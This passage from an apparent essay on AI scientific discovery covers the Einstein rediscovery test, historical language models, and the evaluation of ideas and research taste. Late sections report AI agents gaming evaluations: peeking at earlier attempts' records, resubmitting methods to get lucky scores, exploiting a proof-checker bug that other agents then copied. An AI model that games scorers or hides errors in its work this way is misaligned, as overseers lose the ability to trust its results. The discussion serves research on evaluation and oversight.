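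Predicting a new result would be a better standard. Science 2.0 distinguishes this from explaining a result that people already know, which carries less weight. General relativity also predicts that starlight passing near the sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggests, and astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919. That measurement would be new to a machine with no data after 1911, so examiners could ask it how much the light will bend without deciding whether its mathematics was equivalent to Einstein's. This would not settle the problem of the ether, though, since Lorentz's completed theory would have predicted the same measurements as special relativity.

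### What would prompt the discovery

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model would even start on such a rediscovery. He separates three kinds of reasoning: induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction invents an explanation. He thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction when it requires a truly new idea.

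GPT-6 Astra's results support the part about deduction. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, for less than $3 each on average. Each problem would take a world-class expert nearly a day. The physicists had marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were their own. All the problems called for known methods. The one Astra missed, recovering the equation behind a given curve, sounds more like abduction, but its wording was ambiguous and the other models missed it too.

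The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains why Zahavy chose general relativity as his case. AI systems usually learn by comparing their predictions with reality and reducing the error. Around 1911 there was almost no error to reduce, because Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well and a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, could account for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A machine that learned in this way would have added the planet and kept Newton's theory. Einstein started instead by imagining what a person in free fall would feel, and realised that they would not feel their own weight.

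This is a good argument against a machine that learns only from measurements. But theories can also conflict with each other. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. This contradiction was one of Einstein's reasons for wanting a new theory, and a machine could find it by reading. A machine with a 1911 cutoff also wouldn't need a body to learn the link between gravity and acceleration, because Einstein had already published it.

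Particle physicists have often found new concepts this way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines eight episodes from the history of the Standard Model, the current theory of fundamental particles, and finds that four involved no measurement. For example, physicists proposed the charm quark so that certain unwanted reactions would cancel out in the theory, and experimenters found it years later. The right to request experiments would have helped little with discoveries like these. According to the paper, no known automated discovery system contains a formal theory in which to prove the necessary theorems.

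A machine could also pass for the wrong reason, because the protocol uses only cases in which the old theory turned out to be inadequate. Urbain Le Verrier, the astronomer who blamed a hidden planet for Mercury's orbit, had used the same reasoning in 1846 to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and that led to the discovery of Neptune. A machine that always proposed replacing the theory would do well on Mercury and badly on Uranus. A fair test would therefore include cases where the existing theory was correct, which Benrimoh and colleagues don't propose.

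### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have built historical language models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM and compared it with others on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Tokens of old text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
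|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | none specially | 77% | 52% |

Some of the gap comes from questions that use modern words and facts, but these models are still very weak, in large part because old text is scarce. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are just enough for its 13 billion parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion. *Introducing talkie* says the developers' next step is a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

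The available text may also be the wrong kind. TypewriterLM was trained on English, while Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German. Books from the Harvard Library make up almost 98% of the model's training data. Some of them are about science, but the Royal Society papers that Luo and colleagues added make up only 0.13% of the data.

Michael Hla, who built GPT-1900, has come closest to running the Einstein test. He wanted to see whether a model that had read nothing later than 1900 could work out quantum mechanics, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* After the basic training, he trained the model further on physics texts. He then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on contradictions in physics, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Mentat reports that the model failed.

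This failure is almost no evidence about whether machines can make such discoveries, because a model that does no better than guessing on harder school science questions was unlikely to find quantum mechanics. A success would also have been hard to interpret, because rewarding a model for resolving chosen contradictions is the kind of guidance that Benrimoh and colleagues want to exclude. Hla has since built GPT-1905, which was trained on text about Lorentz's work but not Einstein's. It is better suited to a test on special relativity, but it is no larger than the earlier model.

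Later knowledge also gets into the training data. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff, and that another model, supposedly trained only on text from 1800–1875, printed "Digitized by Google". Hla's Hugging Face model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text written after 1900, so he trained a separate version without it.

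Luo and colleagues took more care than most to keep out later knowledge. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the scanned books. Teaching a model to answer questions normally requires modern examples, but they built the answers from old documents and rejected any answer containing a word that was not in its source, except for a short list of common words. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the first thousand questions to go with these answers, and people checked them for later knowledge.

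To test the result, they measured how improbable 2,344 historical events were according to the model. It gave events after 1913 lower probabilities, as it should, whereas a modern model gave events from every period about the same probability. This is a sensible check for leaked events, but it would be much less likely to catch a leaked idea, such as one sentence about curved space in the preface to a later edition.

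*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930 and found a further weakness in historical models. They were the best at judging which of several given answers came from the period, but much worse than commercial models trained on modern text at writing their own answers. Rediscovery requires a model to produce an idea, so historical models are behind on the ability that matters most for the Einstein test.

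The Einstein test is currently fair only for models that are too weak to pass it, because the models that might be strong enough were trained on data that includes the answer.

### Disguising the answer

If a strong model can't forget relativity, perhaps examiners can stop it from recognising the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a small experiment of this kind with a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. The model was given two rival accounts of some evidence and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing physics. In one episode, distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected, either because an unknown energy was speeding up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust was blocking their light.

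Each episode appeared in its own words, then with every name replaced, and then with the names replaced and the statistics removed as well. The model answered 12 times for each version of each episode:

| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
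| Two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With two choices, guessing scores 50%, so the disguise removed the model's whole advantage. Relativity was the exception because, according to the paper, the formula with √(1 − v²) gives the episode away whatever the symbols are called. Without relativity, the score for disguised questions falls to 35%.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was remembering rather than judging. But the model also did far better with the names on the two made-up episodes, whose outcomes it can hardly have read. Ordinary words may be easier to reason with than arbitrary symbols. If so, the disguise makes a question harder as well as less familiar, and the drop from 87% to 48% overstates how much the model relied on memory. The experiment also covers only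 five episodes and one fairly small model. People find such choices hard too, even with the names. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, backed the wrong account of quasicrystals.

Inventing the physics largely avoids the problem of recognition. Zhang did this for two of his three worlds, but models have often read about the third, Aristotle's mechanics. The models also differed widely, which his overall pass rates don't show. In the world where force equals mass times speed, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each found the right rules in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in one. GPT-5.5 still failed three times because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised, and Claude failed twice because it garbled a rule when restating it. This marking was strict, since a physicist who found the right law but wrote it up clumsily would still get credit for it.

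The failures in Decay World are more informative. Its one basic rule is that everything measurable loses 1% of its value every second. A moving object keeps about 55% of its speed after a minute, and heat, rotation and orbits decay in the same way. The models had to recognize that this one rule, rather than friction or energy loss, explained all four, and none of them completed a whole attempt.

The British research agency ARIA also tests AI scientists on made-up worlds, where the systems run experiments to find hidden rules. ARIA (2026) reports that when records of earlier attempts were visible, some systems tried to read them instead of finding the rules themselves. An Einstein test that let a machine request experiments would need to guard against this as well.

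Another option is to use a discovery too recent to appear in the model's training data. Wolf suggests testing models on a modern equivalent of special relativity. This solves the shortage of text, because developers can make the model as large as they like and train it on as much text as they like. Something similar has already happened in microbiology, where an AI system proposed a hypothesis that matched researchers' unpublished results. But discoveries on the scale of relativity are rare, and a model's training data is seldom more than a year or two old, so examiners might wait decades for a suitable case.

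### Einstein as a yardstick

Hassabis proposed his test for human-level AI. Elon Musk objected that it requires far more than general human intelligence and in effect defines superintelligence, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Musk is right that the test is too hard for human-level AI. If human-level AI means a system that can do what a typical person can, a test for it can't be one that almost everyone who ever lived would have failed.

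Passing the test would not prove that a machine is superintelligent. By Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence must outdo tens of thousands of experts in virtually every field, which Einstein could not have done. Benrimoh and colleagues claim less than Musk does. They say that a system that passed would have matched some of the greatest human insights and might therefore be able to surpass them. In their view, one rediscovery would be remarkable, and five or ten would be extraordinary. They would then give the machine everything people know today and ask it to solve open problems.

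They also concede that a machine that failed the test might still become superintelligent. AI systems depend on large amounts of data, and much less existed in 1905, so a system might fail with the data of that time and still make great discoveries with today's. They reply that people reach human intelligence on far less text than current AI needs, so something in the brain's design must matter more than the quantity of data. They expect at least some future superintelligences to have a design good enough to pass. They may be right, but that would make passing a sign of superintelligence rather than a requirement for it.

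Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks people exaggerate how exceptional Einstein was. He placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein, in that order, on a line of possible minds, with the last two almost side by side. Their brains have the same parts and very nearly the same design. Douglas Hofstadter, one of the critics of BACON, looked at the diagram and said that Einstein should be far to the right.

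They may have had different scales in mind. Evolution took far longer to get from the ancestors people share with chimpanzees to humans than to produce the differences among humans, so Yudkowsky has a strong case if the scale is how hard a mind is to design. But Einstein is far ahead of nearly everyone if the scale is what a mind can achieve. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the source of the achievements. An Einstein locked in an asylum would have the same mind but achieve far less.

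If Yudkowsky is right, a machine that reached ordinary human ability would not stay there for long, and might need only a little more ability to pass the Einstein test. But current AI does not seem to be gaining abilities in the order his line suggests. Astra does work that would take an expert physicist a day for $3, while slightly older models could not keep following one unfamiliar rule. A machine with such uneven abilities might rediscover relativity before it could do everything a typical person can.

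The comparison with Einstein also depends on how many attempts the machine gets. Hundreds of physicists were working on related problems in 1905, and history remembers the one who succeeded. Suppose that a machine has a one in 1,000 chance of finding special relativity each time it tries. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Benrimoh and colleagues want limits on time and computation, partly because a machine that needs much more than the original discoverers did still has room for improvement. Even without limits, the machine has to submit an answer, so it would need to pick out its one correct theory from about 999 wrong ones using only the evidence available in 1905.

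## Evaluation: telling good ideas from bad ones

Picking one correct theory out of a thousand requires evaluation. Boden named evaluation as one of the two bottlenecks, and Wiggins gave it its own set of rules, E. Evaluation is easy in some fields and very hard in others. A computer can check a finished proof without understanding it, but no experiment could have distinguished Einstein's theory from a completed version of Lorentz's.

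### Trying until something works

Computer scientists call the simplest way to combine invention and evaluation "generate-and-test". One part of a program proposes candidates, and another part checks them and keeps those that pass. If the checker never makes a mistake, and each candidate has an independent chance *p* of being right, then the chance of finding at least one right answer in *n* attempts is:

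chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The program needs about 3/*p* attempts to have a 95% chance of success, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is about 3,000 attempts if one candidate in 1,000 is right. Computing power can replace insight in the sense that a program with half the chance per attempt needs twice as many attempts, which a computer twice as fast can make in the same time.

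The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model has a blind spot, its attempts may all fail for the same reason, which might explain some of Astra's repeated failures on the Erdős problems. Each attempt also needs a reasonable chance of success. The earlier example, with a 1% chance of trying each of six surprising steps, needed about a trillion attempts.

This last figure would be far smaller if the program had a way to evaluate unfinished work and recognise each right step as soon as it tried it. It would then need about 100 attempts per step, or 600 in total. Proof checkers don't provide this, because they can confirm that a step follows from the previous ones, but not that it leads anywhere useful.

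### What an unreliable judge does

Now suppose that one idea in 1,000 is good, and that the judge accepts 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. This sounds like a fairly good judge. Here is what happens to 100,000 ideas:

| | Good ideas | Bad ideas | Share that is good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proposed | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Accepted, if 5% of bad ideas pass | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Accepted, if 0.01% of bad ideas pass | 90 | 10 | 90% |

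With the first judge, more than 98% of the accepted ideas are bad. More computing power does not help, because generating ten times as many ideas would mean accepting ten times as many bad ones as well as good ones. Making the judge better at recognising good ideas would not help much either. Even if it accepted all 100 of them, they would make up only 2% of the accepted ideas. To raise that share further, the judge has to get much better at rejecting bad ideas.

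The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted idea is good = (good ideas / bad ideas proposed) × (share of good ideas accepted / share of bad ideas accepted)

The first factor describes the inventor and the second the judge, and they have equal weight. Making the inventor's odds of a good idea ten times better helps as much as cutting the number of bad ideas the judge accepts to a tenth. Our first judge multiplies the odds by 18. If three such judges all had to accept an idea, they would multiply the odds by 18³, or 5,832, and about 85% of the ideas they accepted would be good. This works only if the judges make their mistakes independently, which three copies of the same model are unlikely to do.

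An unreliable judge can still be very useful if a reliable test follows. Given 1,000 ideas, the first judge shortlists about 51. A laboratory could then run 51 experiments instead of 1,000, with a 10% chance that the judge has already rejected the good idea.

### Proof, experiment and taste

People check ideas in several ways, which differ greatly in cost, delay and reliability:

| Method | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
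|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Very low | Seconds to hours | The formal statement may not be the intended one |
| Software tests | Low | Seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers |
| Experiment | A few dollars to billions | Minutes to decades | Noise, and too few repetitions |
| Research taste | Low | Hours for a verdict, often years to learn if it was right | Experts disagree |

Research taste means judging which questions and ideas are worth pursuing before anyone knows the result. It is the least reliable of the four, but researchers must use it to decide which proofs to attempt and which experiments to run.

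These differences explain much of why AI has progressed fastest in mathematics and programming. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method behind many of the recent gains, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt by checking the answer, the proof or the code, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A checker that is reliable and easy to run therefore filters the model's current answers and also raises the chance *p* that its future answers are right. The method is difficult to apply to open-ended work, where no program can mark the attempts.

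Other causes surely contributed. Programmers and mathematicians have put a great deal of their work online, and neither subject needs a laboratory. In biology or chemistry, a machine can propose a mechanism quickly, but as Genewein and colleagues point out, confirming it takes as long as the reactions do.

A checker also shows only whether a result is correct. Lean would accept any number of true but worthless theorems, much like those the early program AM produced.

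### Predicting results before running the experiment

Prediction falls somewhere between checking and taste. A researcher choosing between two experiments can ask a model which will work better, and later find out whether the model was right.

Language models can be good at predicting research results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that they beat specialists on a test of this, and were right more often when they were confident. But *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested models on 1,585 pairs of ideas from AI research, and leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance at picking which idea in each pair had worked better.

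Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested much newer models. They started from working programs for eight tasks, such as recognising dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. Three models proposed 288 changes to these programs and carried them out. Five models then predicted the new score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3, the weakest model.

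R² also indicates how useful a model would be for choosing among many ideas. If the gains from ideas follow a bell curve, the idea that a judge ranks highest will on average deliver this fraction of the best idea's gain:

fraction of the best gain = √R²

For Opus 5.5 this is √0.49, or 70%, and for Kimi K3 it is 36%. More ideas can make up for poor judgement, but only in very large numbers. On the same assumption, Opus 5.5 would need about 3,500 ideas to pick one as good as a perfect judge would pick from 100. Kimi K3 would need hundreds of billions.

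These figures may overstate the models' ability. The researchers had asked that half of the changes make the score worse, so that the results would cover a wide range. Good and bad changes are probably harder to tell apart on a real shortlist, where every idea is meant to help. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks, with Astra's R² ranging from 0.81 to 0.02.

Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes, but this criticism may be too harsh. A forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme results than the ones that occur, just as a sensible weather forecast seldom predicts a record temperature. A calculation from the published figures shows that Opus 5.5 predicted slightly too much change on average, since the real changes were about 80% as large as its predictions.

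More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. So extra computation can somewhat improve a model's judgement as well as produce more ideas, at least if the model already has some judgement.

### Can a machine learn taste?

Taste is harder to test than prediction. A prediction has a measurable right answer, but testing taste first requires a standard for what counts as a worthwhile idea.

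Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same field and year, drawn from 2.1 million scientific papers, and trained models to pick the one with more citations from titles and summaries alone. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters from 70% to 83%. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data. GPT-5.4, a much more general model, scored 82% without this training.

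This shows that models can learn to predict what scientists will cite, which is related to taste but not the same thing. In one example, the trained model compared the papers' publication dates, the popularity of their topics and their likely "citation momentum". These comparisons can be made without checking whether the papers are right. Citations are also a poor guide to ideas that are ahead of their time. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity until 1900, so even a perfect predictor of early citations would have rated it low.

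Tong and colleagues then used their judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Its proposals won more comparisons than the untrained model's. But a model rewarded by a citation predictor may learn to write proposals that merely sound influential, and in the studies where people carried out such ideas, promising proposals often disappointed.

The alternative is to ask researchers. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time where they felt strongly. Agreement reached 77% on the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, which Baig and colleagues had chosen because one proposal scored at least two points higher out of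 five. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5 may be no better than chance. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know whether the researchers' judgments were right.

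Peer review has the same problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Because reviewers disagree this much, even a model with perfect judgement could not get a perfect score on a test such as *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares models' judgements of 1,099 proposals with conference reviewers' scores.

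Unlike weather forecasters, researchers may wait years to find out whether they chose the right direction, and they rarely learn what would have come of another. With so little feedback, we would expect human research taste to be fairly poor, and these results suggest that it is. A machine might therefore surpass humans at choosing directions without being very good at it.

### The same model with and without a score

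Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how important it is to have something to measure. Both mainly used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent is a model that can use tools, write and run programs, and work for a long time without help.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave their agents a measurable goal. Working in teams of five for up to 48 hours, the agents tried to train small language models out of bad habits such as deception, or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each training method took about 30 minutes to run, and the agents then received a score for each of several tests:

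share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

The agents improved the models on all ten bad habits, and the gains carried over to tests they had never seen. For seven of the habits, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

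Chen and colleagues make clear that the contest was unequal. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was.

A second comparison is more relevant to taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Choosing a good starting point matters less when an agent can try an idea, get a score within the hour and try another.

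Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no such score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus money for experiments, to answer each question and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then reviewed the results.

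The agents did all the engineering: they read the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Both authors still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong after forming their initial ideas, which both authors found reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, gave them all up within 14 hours, and argued that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

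The agents also had AI reviewers. One of them, a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, although they needed better experiments or a fresh start. The AI reviews mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

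Kirgis and colleagues suggest, on evidence they admit is thin, that the models were better at judging research than at doing it. That is possible, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

There are other reasons for caution. The study covers only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not just report failure. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same way, but stronger models have appeared since.

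The two studies also set different standards, since beating an untested idea is easier than producing work fit for a leading conference. Still, it is striking that the same model improved steadily when it had a score but stopped so early when it had to decide what counted as progress.

OpenAI divides its work in a similar way. *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using about three days of agents' work for every day of human work. Yet people "still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also has safety reasons for leaving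 people in charge of choosing research directions, so this doesn't prove that the models have poor taste.

### The evaluation problem

Scores are helpful, but creating them for everything may fail because every automatic scorer has faults, and a powerful enough search will find them. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem".

Suppose one candidate in a billion solves a problem, and one in a million gets full marks by exploiting a bug in the scorer. A program that makes 1,000 attempts will probably find neither, and its users will think the scorer works. A program that makes ten million attempts will find about ten candidates that exploit the bug and almost certainly no solution. So more computation can turn a harmless bug into the main source of high scores.

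*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from physics of a bad idea passing a test. Scientists often want to replace a complicated system with a simpler description, and one common test is whether the description can predict its own future. The paper tried a description that represents every state as zero, so it always correctly predicts that the next state will be zero. This useless description passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

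A second test, which checks whether the description preserves measurable quantities, rejected it every time. In a separate set of artificial systems, the two tests together accepted all 24 correct descriptions and none of the 72 empty ones. But when a program had to estimate the correct descriptions from data, only 17 of the 24 passed. Stricter tests reject more bad ideas, but they can also reject good ideas that are slightly imprecise.

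Models sometimes exploit such faults knowingly. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Proof checkers are also vulnerable. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where an agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some protested, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

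Using several tests helps. When Chen and colleagues had their agents optimise for only one test, the improvements did not carry over to other tests. Genewein and colleagues also suggest having AI systems write new tests continually or compete against each other. Another option is to set a broad goal such as scientific progress, which is harder to fake. But such a goal rarely gives feedback, and frequent feedback is the main advantage of a score.

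Evaluation also becomes harder when machines are better than people at the work, because human experts can no longer compare the machine's answer with their own and can't read its output fast enough. This is less of a problem when the work has visible results. Nobody had to understand Move 37 to see that AlphaGo won the game, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works even if no one knows how the machine arrived at it.

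The serious mistakes are the ones that show up late or not at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research contains many tasks where this happens. AI systems doing this research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that both people and other AI systems might miss. People would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. As with the three judges, adding more AI reviewers would help only if they didn't share the same blind spots.

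### Is evaluation scarcer than invention?

Many people conclude from this that good ideas are now plentiful but judgement is scarce. Bansal and colleagues say that proposing ideas now takes little time and few resources, while testing them is still slow.

The Erdős problems are a clear counterexample. The proof checker was extremely reliable and cost almost nothing to use, yet Astra failed on most of the problems however much Epoch AI spent. Astra lacked the ideas, so better evaluation of finished proofs would not have helped.

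*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the research that people went on to do in four fields. The models chose many of the same topics and general methods but seldom the same concrete approaches. They matched specific ideas at only about 18% of the human level. Experts who did not know where the proposals came from gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human shared. This suggests that those ideas were not brilliant ones that people had missed, though experts can undervalue unfamiliar ideas, as the commentator on Move 37 did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that working out exactly what to do is harder than finding a direction. This fits what happened to the two agents whose papers were rejected. They began with sensible hypotheses but got stuck when the first experiments failed.

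Invention and evaluation are also hard to separate. A mathematician who tries only three approaches may have rejected a hundred others without writing them down. Much of this skill is judgement, though to an observer it looks like a talent for having good ideas. In the earlier example, the same inventor takes 600 attempts or a trillion, depending only on whether something can recognise a good step.

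The best argument that evaluation matters more than invention is that it can improve invention, while invention does much less to improve evaluation. Developers can use a reliable checker to train a model to have better ideas, as they have done in mathematics and programming, but generating more ideas doesn't show which ones are good. A field without a good checker is therefore likely to remain short of both good ideas and ways to identify them.

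How much taste a superintelligence would need therefore depends on how quickly it can test ideas. In programming, it could try almost everything that seemed remotely promising. But under Genewein and colleagues' standard, it has only about a year. If each experiment takes six months, it can run only two rounds. It can run many experiments at once, but only the first round's results can guide the second, so it would have to choose its experiments very well.

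## World-views: whether a superintelligence needs a connected picture of the world

A researcher can choose two rounds of experiments well only by seeing what each possible result would mean for everything else they believe. People who think a superintelligence needs a world-view usually have this sort of judgement in mind.

A world-view is more than a store of facts or a world model. A store of facts might include that water expands when it freezes. A world model predicts how an environment will respond to events and actions, for example that a full bottle left in the freezer will crack. A world-view connects the expansion of ice to the splitting of rocks, the survival of fish under a frozen lake and the arrangement of water molecules. It also includes standards of importance. Someone with a scientific world-view would be startled by a report of water that shrank as it froze in an ordinary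 freezer, but would hardly notice one of another cracked bottle.

An encyclopedia has facts without a world model. A chess program has a perfect model of the board and no world-view at all.

### Relevance, anomalies and taste

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that no stock of facts is enough, because a machine also has to identify which facts matter in a given situation. Adding facts about relevance only postpones the problem, since the machine then has to determine when those apply. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from neutral facts. They have bodies, needs and projects, so they see things as useful or threatening from the outset.

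AI researchers already knew a narrower version of the difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the "frame problem" in 1969. A program that reasons by logic needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged, such as that painting a wall does not move the furniture. With 20 actions and 100 facts, there could be up to 2,000 of these statements. Logicians later found compact ways to write them, but philosophers were more interested in how a machine could ignore what doesn't matter without first considering it. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose battery is on a wagon in a room with a bomb. The robot plans to pull the wagon out, but the bomb goes off while it is still working through every consequence of the plan, including that the walls will not change colour.

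Language models have greatly weakened this argument. They usually pick out what matters in a question without listing what doesn't, and nobody gave them rules for doing so. In response to an earlier generation of neural networks, Dreyfus argued that such networks would generalise as people do only if they shared human needs and a human body. That prediction now looks wrong. But the models learned from text written by people who had needs and bodies, so their sense of relevance may come from those people and may be less reliable on questions that no human has thought about.

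W. V. Quine gave a different reason for connecting beliefs in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that observations test beliefs only in groups. For example, astronomers predicted the path of Uranus using Newton's law, a list of planets, estimates of their masses and assumptions about telescopes. When Uranus strayed from that path, the error could have been in any of these. If ten assumptions together imply a false prediction, at least one of them is wrong, which leaves 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of false assumptions. Logic alone can't determine which combination is the right one. Quine thought people prefer the change that disturbs their other beliefs least, and to find it they need some idea of how those beliefs depend on each other.

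No finite mind can follow this advice completely. Even 138 independent yes-or-no beliefs allow 2^138, or about 3.5 × 10^41, combinations of true and false. A computer that tried a billion billion combinations per second could need about 10^16 years to find out whether any was consistent with everything else it believed. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case. Any real world-view must therefore be closely connected in some places and loosely connected in others.

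In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described how a shared framework, which he called a "paradigm", affects what scientists notice. A paradigm includes concepts, standards and model solutions. It creates the expectations that make an anomaly stand out, but those expectations can also hide things. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded Uranus at least 17 times and took it for a star. William Herschel then saw that it had a visible disc and announced that it was a comet. Astronomers accepted that it was a planet only after months of calculation.

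Kuhn's history therefore supports having a world-view that one can revise. Zhang's experiment with invented physics suggests that revision is hard for machines too. In Decay World, the models kept reverting to ordinary physics because their picture of the world was connected enough to interfere with applying the invented rules.

The argument from art is that a work's value can depend on things nobody can see in it. In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited copies of the shipping cartons for Brillo soap pads. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that their appearance could not be what made them art, because the ordinary cartons looked much the same. Judging them required knowledge of the history of art and the theories that artists were responding to.

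In *The Road to Superintelligence*, Chace (2025) lists 21 things that people had and machines lacked, including taste and cultural grounding. He thought that once machines had them all, superintelligence would have arrived, or very nearly arrived. However, he defines superintelligence as the ability to do any cognitive task an adult human can, which is much less than most definitions require.

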